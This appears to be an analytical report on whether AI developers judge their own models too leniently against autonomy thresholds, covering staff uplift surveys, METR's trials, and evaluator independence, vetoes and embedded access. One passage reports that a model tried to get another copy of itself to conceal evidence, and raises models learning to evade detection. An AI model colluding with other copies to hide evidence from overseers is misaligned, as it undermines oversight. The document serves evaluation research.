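Anthropic's staff have reported that the company's models make them work much faster, and several outside researchers have thought the reported gains too high. So outsiders do not always rate the models as more capable than developers do. But these disputes were about the size of the speedup, and none of the outsiders rejected a developer's announcement that a model had crossed an autonomy threshold.

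### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at least four times between November 2025 and October 2026.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude | How much more productive Claude Opus 4.5 made them | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | 16 technical staff | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, range 1.3x to 8x |
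| March 2026 | 130 people from research teams | Their output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have had anyway | Median about 4x |
| October 2026 | Staff who voted by emoji on Slack | How much faster the best internal model made them at their own work | Average about 12x |

The median did not change between the first two surveys, but Anthropic surveyed heavy users first and a broader group second, which could have hidden a rise. The March poll had the largest sample and the most careful question. Anthropic called the result plausible in *When AI builds itself* but expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower". The Decoder reported that the company cited METR's research as a reason.

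The phrase about projects they would have had anyway matters because AI changes what people choose to work on. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained the problem in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). People thinking about uplift tend to ask how long their current work would take without AI, and in April Greenblatt thought the answer might be 3 to 20 times as long. He preferred to ask how much faster people would have to work without AI tools to be just as happy as they are with them. For engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, he put that figure at about 1.6 times.

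Suppose an engineer works a 40-hour week with AI. She spends 30 hours on core work that would take 45 hours without AI, and ten hours making dashboards that would take 115. All of this would take 160 hours without AI, so she reports an uplift of four. But she would never have made the dashboards without AI, and they are worth only as much as three hours of core work done without it. She has therefore done 48 hours' worth of work in 40, an uplift of 1.2. The wording of the March poll should have excluded most work like the dashboards, which makes its 4x figure harder to dismiss.

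### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

Much of the doubt about such reports goes back to a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, writes that AI slowed the developers down by about 20% on average, while they believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

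So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 120 minutes with it, and the developer thought it had taken about 80, overestimating the speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their 4x estimate in March should have been about 2.7x, and their 12x estimate in October about 8x. Their error could easily be smaller, since Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to inexperience with AI, which does not apply to Anthropic. It could also easily be larger, since people who build a model probably have more reason than most to believe in it.

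According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, new data suggested that more recent models speed developers up rather than slow them down. METR could no longer measure by how much, because some developers refused to take part, or kept back certain tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. If AI halved the time for four tasks out of ten and made no difference to the other six, and developers kept back those four, the trial would show no speed-up. Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, so the time they took over each task was a poorer measure of how much they got done. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

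The trial is therefore still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity, but no longer suggests that AI makes them slower. In a later METR survey (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been in March 2025, and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first estimate covers roughly the time of the trial, when METR measured a slowdown among a different group. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind. After an early look at what respondents had published, METR thought the highest estimates were plausibly too high.

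### Eight times the code, less than three times the research

Anthropic also had a measure that did not depend on opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa worked out how much more research the extra code might represent. He used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which

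research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If they spent half their time on it, and AI does nothing for the other half, eight times the code gives 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research. Researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results, and in this example they do no more of that than before.

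Kwa's estimate stays close to 2.8 under a wide range of assumptions about how well coding and other research work can replace each other. Kwa argues that if extra code were nearly worthless without more of the other work, researchers would have stopped writing so much of it. In the extreme case, every unit of research needs fixed amounts of both. Even if coding became instant, researchers who used to spend half their time on it could then only double the time they spent on everything else, so they would need only twice as much code. The actual rise was eightfold, which suggests that more code was still worth having.

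This reasoning depends on researchers using their time sensibly and on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be, and neither is certain. In METR's trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it, though this estimate is very rough. If the same holds at Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which reduces the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

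Kwa still thought the uplift was probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. One of his reasons was that most of the increase in code came when AI was already writing most of it. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, then rose to 5.8 times and to eight times within two quarters, and he had heard that the newer models were not much wordier. His colleague Nate Rush was less convinced and suggested that wordiness and low-value code might reduce the eightfold rise to about 2.5 times as much useful code. By Kwa's formula, that would be an uplift of only 1.6, the same as Greenblatt's figure for engineering in April.

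Kwa, Rush and Greenblatt all had reasons to think the uplift was less than the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, but disagreed about how much less. Kwa's estimate is closer to what Anthropic itself believed, since the company had also lowered its staff's figure.

### A forecast that came out too low

In April, Greenblatt put the engineering speed-up at 1.6 but thought AI was making overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Besides the limits on computing power, he noted that engineering is only part of research labour and that better algorithms account for only part of progress, perhaps 60% to 80%.

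Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a very similar figure on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026. He estimated that coding models were providing a total speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. In the same month, Anthropic published the survey in which its staff reported a median uplift of 100%. The staff were describing their own work and Amodei was describing the combined effect, so both could have been right. Greenblatt's estimate shows a large disagreement with Anthropic if it is compared with the staff survey, but almost none if it is compared with Amodei's figure.

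Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration either. METR's main estimate for October was later about 1.9 times, or about 1.7 counting only the 80% of the increase that METR attributed to AI. METR would not have been surprised by a true total of 1.3, so Greenblatt may still prove right, but only at the very top of his range.

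Anthropic estimated its acceleration at 1.5 or more in late September, before METR published. This is the clearest case of a developer estimating its own acceleration to be higher than an outsider had forecast, and the result of METR's investigation was closer to the developer's estimate.

Greenblatt's organisation had underestimated the models in other ways. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author had expected AI progress to be a little slower in 2026 than in 2025, then changed his mind. He had also guessed that models' time horizons would be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

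Forecasts of future models show a similar difference. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave reasons for scepticism. But the disagreement was about models that did not exist yet, so it is weak evidence about how either side reads test results.

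### High uplift and no crossing

A developer can report that its staff work four times faster and still deny that AI has doubled its progress if little enough of that speedup carries over into progress. Estimates of how much carries over differ enormously.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the acceleration due to AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling. It estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which implies an uplift of about 40x, given the staff's median of 4x. Cotra later estimated that a doubling would take an uplift of about 10x. Kwa used a formula from Greenblatt in which the research speed-up is the uplift raised to the power 0.55. By that formula, a doubling takes an uplift of only 3.5x.

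By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of four would have made Anthropic's research about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). To deny that progress had doubled, Anthropic had to discount its staff's reports or assume that uplift adds less to progress than the formula implies, and it did both. Greenblatt and Kwa also discounted the staff's answers, and in April neither thought that progress had doubled, though their reasoning differed from Anthropic's. Kwa's simplest estimate of the uplift, 2.8, gives a speed-up of 1.77.

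An outsider can consistently believe that Anthropic's staff overrate their models and that Anthropic too easily rules out having crossed its threshold. Suppose the staff report an uplift of 15 when the true figure is 10, and Anthropic thinks a doubling takes an uplift of 40 when it takes only 10. Anthropic has then just reached a threshold it believes is far off, even though its staff exaggerate how much the models help them.

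Kwa had a related worry. He estimated that, by Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to automate more than 90% of coding to meet Anthropic's threshold. If computing power grew eightfold in the meantime, research could already be about five times as fast, because the threshold excludes gains from extra computing power. His objection is to the threshold itself, so someone who believes the staff surveys are inflated could also make it.

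For the same reason, these disputes do little to offset the cases in which developers looked lenient. In a true counterexample, a developer would conclude that its model had crossed an autonomy threshold, or that it could not rule this out, and an informed outsider would reply that the model was clearly below it. OpenAI's decision in November to rate GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement gave outsiders a chance to object in this way, but there is no detailed outside assessment to compare with it.

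### Would a company rather exaggerate ability or play down danger?

Anthropic has a large commercial stake in showing uplift. Customers pay for Claude because they expect it to make their own staff faster, so a report that Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code is a good advertisement. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

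A company has more to lose than to gain from announcing that it has crossed a danger threshold. Commercial interest could therefore lead it to report high figures for what its models do for users and low figures for how close they are to a threshold. It can do both without contradicting itself, for example by boasting that its engineers work four times faster and adding, in a separate document, that its research has not doubled in speed.

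Anthropic's statements in 2026 partly fit this pattern. It publicized its staff's estimate of a 4x productivity gain, and in August it left out of its public report that its progress had plausibly doubled. But both choices have innocent explanations. METR's trial showed that people with nothing to sell also overrate their own productivity, and a company may prefer to publish its central estimate. Anthropic also warned that both the 4x and the eightfold rise in code were probably too high, which made the figures less effective as advertising.

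Anthropic used these figures to argue that AI might soon be able to build its own successors and that people could lose control of such systems, so it did not publish them only to impress customers. Chan and Huamani reported that on 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A company that wanted only to play down danger would probably not have issued these warnings.

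However, a warning about the near future can also be good for business. It lets a company tell investors that its models are extraordinarily powerful while avoiding the obligations that would follow if it had already crossed a threshold. The warning may also commit the company to little, since Anthropic had said that it would slow down only if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. The most convenient message for a developer may therefore be that its models are very close to a threshold but have not reached it. Anthropic's share filing, in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold, fits that description, but a company that honestly believed it was just below the threshold could have written the same thing.

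## Do outside evaluators have leanings of their own?

Outside evaluators have interests of their own, just as developers have a commercial interest in placing their models just short of a threshold. METR has a reason to agree with developers because it needs them to keep giving it access, but it also has a reason to find danger because it exists partly to warn people about losing control of AI. Watchdogs have much less reason to agree with developers, since they need no access and win attention by finding fault. The contracts METR worked under in 2026 could have kept its disagreements with developers from the public, though METR reports no case in which a company made it change a conclusion.

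### Free tokens and shared offices

METR has taken no money from AI companies. It depends on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning companies let it run their models without paying, and it uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and estimates that METR's free supply is worth millions of dollars. METR could probably use donors' money to buy tokens instead. But only the developer can give it access to unreleased models or private data, so losing that access would harm METR most.

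Gyges also describes personal and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also recently received $10 million from a programme at the think tank RAND. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI whose own main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

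Pressures like these would lead METR to agree with developers too often, which would make developers look fairer than they are. If these pressures influenced METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its acceleration threshold, they probably made the finding milder.

### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

Companies can also influence an evaluation through its contract. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would look only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

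Anthropic could veto METR's May review of its case on automated research and an October review of its case on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto the report. However, any of them could have withdrawn earlier without the public knowing.

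| Work in 2026 | What the company could do | Reported changes and removals |
|---|---|---|
| METR, automated research at Anthropic, May | Veto publication | Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR, risks inside four companies, May | Redact its own non-public information, or withdraw silently | Minor edits for accuracy; some supporting details removed; some unflattering claims left out by choice |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Refuse approval, and block risk conclusions that relied on non-public information | No change to conclusions or tone |
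| Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment at Anthropic, October | Veto publication and redact any part | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
| METR, acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed; main conclusions published freely |
| METR, automated research at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information | The review describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |

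A veto can matter even if nobody uses it, because an evaluator may soften a report in advance. METR admits to some softening in the *Frontier Risk Report*, even though no company could veto it. Because METR needs good working relationships with companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but the report would favour the companies if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard.

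Companies' right to withdraw silently could distort the record even more. Suppose ten companies take part, the evaluator would dispute the verdicts of three, and two of those three withdraw. Readers then see one dispute among eight companies, or 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%. They cannot correct for this because they do not know that any company withdrew.

METR has clearly disagreed with a developer's verdict only once, in a November review that Anthropic could redact but, by METR's account, not veto. That case was much closer to the threshold than earlier ones, and the possibility of a veto had not stopped METR from calling Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, so veto rights may not be why METR hadn't disagreed before.

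### Evaluators inside the building

On 14 October METR published its approach to risk assessment. The transparency rule in it, which METR applied in November, allows METR to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material, though readers still do not see that material. In the spring METR had mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant, and readers were not told that companies had removed interesting details that supported its main claims.

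METR has also proposed that evaluators inside companies study whether training might hide signs of worse misalignment, whether AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities. Only the last is directly relevant to an acceleration threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a day after METR's statement, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to see this material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants them to know how evaluations of frontier models can go wrong, to hold no equity in the company, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working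 with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published risk analysis. Anthropic therefore keeps some power to remove the evidence behind METR's conclusions, although it cannot block the conclusions themselves.

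Working inside the company makes METR better informed but also gives it more to lose. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replied that bank supervisors are backed by law, while Anthropic can remove METR. Gyges also doubted that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands of employees.

OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive.

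Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which can be more capable than any the public has seen.

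Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI has more reason to confirm reassuring remarks than alarming ones, so Apollo's published findings could be milder than what employees told it. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

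Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that another condition OpenAI wants is time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw. But if assessors find that a model has crossed an autonomy threshold, there may be nothing to fix, and the delay would only postpone the warning.

OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They may therefore produce few verdicts on autonomy to compare with the company's own.

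### Reasons to find danger

METR says its mission is to publish evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and argues that humanity could lose control of AI systems. An organisation with that purpose tends to attract staff and donors who already consider the danger serious. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) wrote in a personal capacity that durably reducing the risk will probably require common standards, enforced internationally on all companies.

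People who start with different expectations may reach different verdicts without misreading the evidence. Suppose one reader is 10% confident that a model has crossed a threshold, and another is 40% confident. Both then see a test result that is twice as likely if the model has crossed it. The first reader becomes 18% confident and the second 57%. The first might publish a report ruling out a crossing and the second a warning, although they agree on how strong the evidence is.

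If outside evaluators overrated current models because they worry about future AI, developers would look more lenient than they are. But people with that worry do not always overrate current models. METR's team had not expected AI progress to accelerate substantially in 2026, and neither had Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR now lists among its researchers. METR would also lose credibility with companies and scientists if it raised a false alarm.

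Watchdogs have less to restrain them. They do not need a company's permission to publish, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if they examine a company's verdict and find it reasonable. If a watchdog checks 20 rule-outs, accepts 17 and publishes only its complaints about the other three, all its published findings will be disagreements, even if it judged each case fairly. Journalists are also more likely to report the three complaints than an announcement that the other 17 were fine.

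Donors can strengthen the tendency. People who fund a campaign for stricter rules usually believe that the current rules are too weak, and a group that keeps finding companies blameless may struggle to keep their support. Its complaints can still be right. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode by writing that the public benefits from people "whose job is to scrutinize the actions of frontier AI companies". But a person with that job is more likely to look for a company's mistakes than for cases in which it was too cautious.

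Outside evaluators also influence one another. The UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors and partners, so when the two reach similar conclusions, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations.

### What access does to an honest reader

Private evidence can reassure a fair-minded outsider or make them more doubtful. In June, benchmark scores that OpenAI shared privately helped convince METR that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. In the autumn, METR became more doubtful about Anthropic's public statement on acceleration because the private report, by Brinsa's account, expressed less certainty than the public one.

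People with different access can also draw different conclusions from the same fact. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, because this suggested that the company would also catch more serious misalignment. Someone who knew about the incidents but not about OpenAI's monitoring could reasonably have become more worried. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

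Access helps less when the developer chooses everything the evaluator sees. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. A reader of such a report can find gaps in the argument but is unlikely to discover facts the company left out. If developers tend to leave out alarming facts, such reviews will agree with them too often. An outsider with no private evidence may instead overestimate a model's autonomy, because they see its impressive test scores but not its everyday failures.

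Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. Companies would then find it harder to get away with choosing "overly-friendly evaluators". Publication would expose an overly hostile evaluator just as well. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing all its evidence in November.

### Which outside verdicts are least exposed?

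An evaluator is under the least pressure from a developer when it tests a public model independently, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The developer cannot veto such a test or choose what evidence the evaluator sees. But the evaluator learns nothing about how much the model speeds up research inside the company, so this method works better for measuring time horizons than for assessing acceleration thresholds. Government institutes do not depend on donations, but they still need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, and they have not ruled on the autonomy thresholds.

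A verdict deserves more weight when it goes against the leanings of whoever reached it. METR's May review did so in two ways. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate when Anthropic could have blocked publication, and it accepted that the risk was very low even though METR exists to warn of such risks. A watchdog's complaint about a rule-out is weaker evidence, because the watchdog probably wouldn't have published a statement if it had agreed. A watchdog's announcement that a company had been too cautious about its model would be very persuasive.

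It is harder to tell whether a leaning shaped METR's November verdict on Anthropic's acceleration threshold. METR had extensive private data, reported no company veto, and had a valuable relationship with Anthropic that disagreeing might have damaged. But the verdict fits METR's general concern about AI, and readers cannot check most of the evidence. The best support for the verdict comes from Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate and had written privately that progress had plausibly more than doubled.

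## What would a fair test of systematic leniency need?

A fair test would give the same evidence to people who work for AI developers and people who don't, ask both groups how likely it is that the model has crossed a threshold, and later check which group was closer to the truth. It would have to cover a representative set of models, not just the ones people argued about. The comparisons of developers with METR and the Midas Project fall well short of this, but researchers have run similar tests on pollution auditors, drug trials and forensic psychologists.

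### A complete list of verdicts

A fair test needs every verdict the developers reached over some period, including those nobody disputed. Otherwise the sample depends on which verdicts people chose to dispute. Suppose developers published 40 verdicts, and careful outsiders would judge five of them more strictly than the developers did and another five more leniently. If outsiders examine only the ten verdicts that look most suspicious, they may find all five where the developers were more lenient and none where they were stricter. The developers would then appear lenient even though their full record is balanced.

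The organiser should decide what to include before anyone knows the results. The test could cover every autonomy verdict in a year's system cards and risk reports, verdicts on models that developers use only internally, and any review that a company withdrew from after an evaluator had started it. If the full list is too long to read, the organiser can take a random sample. Companies that publish no verdicts should appear on the list as missing, because a test without them would describe only the more open developers.

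### The same evidence, wording and date

A fair test would give developers and outside evaluators the same evidence, limited to what was available on the day the developer made its decision. Anthropic and METR did not have the same evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, because METR also had evidence from months of public use.

The file should contain raw records as well as the developer's summary of them. If readers saw only Anthropic's final count from the Opus 4.6 staff survey, they might all agree with the company's verdict, and the test would miss any leniency in how it reached that count. Even with raw records, readers cannot detect leniency in a developer's choice of tests or in how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. The organiser can partly make up for this by asking readers what further evidence they would want.

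Both groups also need the threshold wording in force that day, since the same progress could meet one of Anthropic's April and July thresholds but not the other. Where the wording is ambiguous, they should answer for each meaning. For Google's automation threshold, for example, they would give one probability that the company's model can do the work of at least one research team and another that it can do the work of every team. If the two groups agree on both probabilities, their dispute was about the wording.

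### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Readers should state how probable they think a crossing is, not only whether they rule it out. If everyone rules out a crossing when its probability is below 5%, readers who estimate 0.1% and 4% reach the same verdict, even though one thinks a crossing 40 times as likely as the other does. Two readers with close estimates, such as 4% and 6%, would disagree. Probabilities would show the size of both differences, so even models far below a threshold would provide some information. Readers should also state the highest probability at which they would still rule out a crossing, so that the organiser can tell whether developers estimate lower probabilities or accept higher ones.

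### How many disagreements would be enough?

Suppose a complete list produces nine yes-or-no disagreements, and the developer is the more lenient reader in eight. If neither side were systematically more lenient, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses have 512 equally likely outcomes, and in 20 of them at least eight tosses match. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about 4% of the time. Researchers call this calculation a two-sided sign test, and they usually treat a result below 5% as evidence of a systematic difference. A split of seven to two would not meet that threshold, because chance would produce a split at least that lopsided 18% of the time.

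A small test can also miss systematic leniency that exists. The table assumes that developers are truly the more lenient side in 75% of disagreements.

| Disagreements | Smallest split that passes the 5% test | Chance of detecting the 75% lean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0% |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 18% |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 30% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 62% |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 80% |

The two disagreements found so far, METR's with Anthropic and the Midas Project's with OpenAI, are far too few to test for systematic leniency. At METR's rate of one disagreement in ten cases, collecting 30 disagreements would take about 300 cases. The organiser could reach 30 with fewer cases by choosing models that seem close to a threshold, as long as it chooses them before seeing anyone's verdict.

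The table also assumes that the disagreements are independent, but those about one company's models may share a cause. Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if the disagreements are unrelated and 1 if they are all copies of each other. When *n* disagreements come in groups of *m* with correlation *r*, they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Suppose three developers contribute ten disagreements each, with a correlation of 0.3. The 30 disagreements are then worth 30 / 3.7, or about eight. A split of 21 to 9 would seem to pass the test, but the nearest split of eight is six to two, and chance produces one at least that lopsided 29% of the time.

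Collecting more disagreements from the same three companies would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.3 within each company, three companies can never provide more than the equivalent of ten independent disagreements (3 / 0.3), however many verdicts they publish. Seven disagreements from each of the twelve developers with safety frameworks would be equivalent to 30 independent ones. A test of whether Anthropic alone is lenient would not need the other companies, but its result could not be generalized to them.

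Several comparisons can also share the same outside reader. If METR is the only one, any strictness peculiar to METR affects every comparison. *FUSE* (2026), a study of tests for dangerous AI capabilities, had three experts in chemical and biological safety score 100 transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. Their scores agreed closely, at 0.91 for one set and 0.85 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement, but one expert was consistently stricter. If that expert had been the only outside reader and one of the others the only reader from a developer, a personal difference in strictness would have looked like an effect of who employed them.

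Experts sometimes agree much less than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI safety in mental health, agreement between three experts was below 0.40 on every factor they rated. They differed most on the items with the highest stakes, and they disagreed because of their clinical principles rather than carelessness. A fair test therefore needs several readers on each side, so that the organiser can compare the gap between the groups with the differences within each group.

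### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay auditors, who reported the plants' emissions to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the arrangement in four ways:

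- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was usually less than a proper audit cost.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

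Auditors' reports were unreliable under the old arrangement. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

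The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution, mainly the heaviest polluters. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects experimentally. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself helped.

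Researchers could repeat the comparison of the same auditors under two sets of rules. METR could review files under two kinds of contract, assigned at random, one that lets the developer veto publication and one that doesn't. Any consistent difference between the reviews would then come from the contracts. Researchers could also check whether numerical estimates cluster just below thresholds. Anthropic's 1.97 is only one estimate, and a company whose progress is speeding up will pass through the range just below two whether or not it is lenient.

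The Gujarat results are weak evidence of how large any leniency among AI developers would be. The auditors there made up readings, whereas critics suspect AI developers of interpreting real evidence too generously. The engineers could also check an auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney, typically ten days later, but nobody can measure so directly whether a model could replace a research staff.

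### Drug companies and their trials

Medicine has a much longer record of comparing researchers who have a stake in the result with those who have less of a stake. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about two thirds of the sponsored ones would.

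Conclusions also agreed with results less often in sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. This is the finding closest to a lenient reading, though it rests on only six papers. Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks of method, and did better on blinding. A developer could likewise follow every rule for running and reporting its tests and still draw overly favourable conclusions.

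Still, the sponsored and independent studies often tested different products. Companies may fund trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success, which would make sponsored results better even if everyone read the data fairly. Giving developers and outside evaluators the same evidence avoids this problem.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding and comes closer to isolating the effect of who analyses the data. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. When only the industry's own analysts analysed the data, 93% of trials favoured the sponsor, compared with 87% of the other trials. Chance could explain that last difference, so even 409 trials were too few to show whether it matters who analyses the data.

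### Experts who knew which side had hired them

The best model for a test of AI developers is an experiment on forensic experts, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013). The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender's risk. They deceived some experts into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

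*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that the effect was clearer on the less standardized of the two scoring systems. That is a reason to worry about AI thresholds, which leave much to the reader's judgment. But Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment gave a weaker result. They asked 159 people with relevant training to assess the credibility of a statement in a child abuse case, telling each that the defence, the prosecution's side or the court had hired them. The final credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the statement than those on the prosecution's side did.

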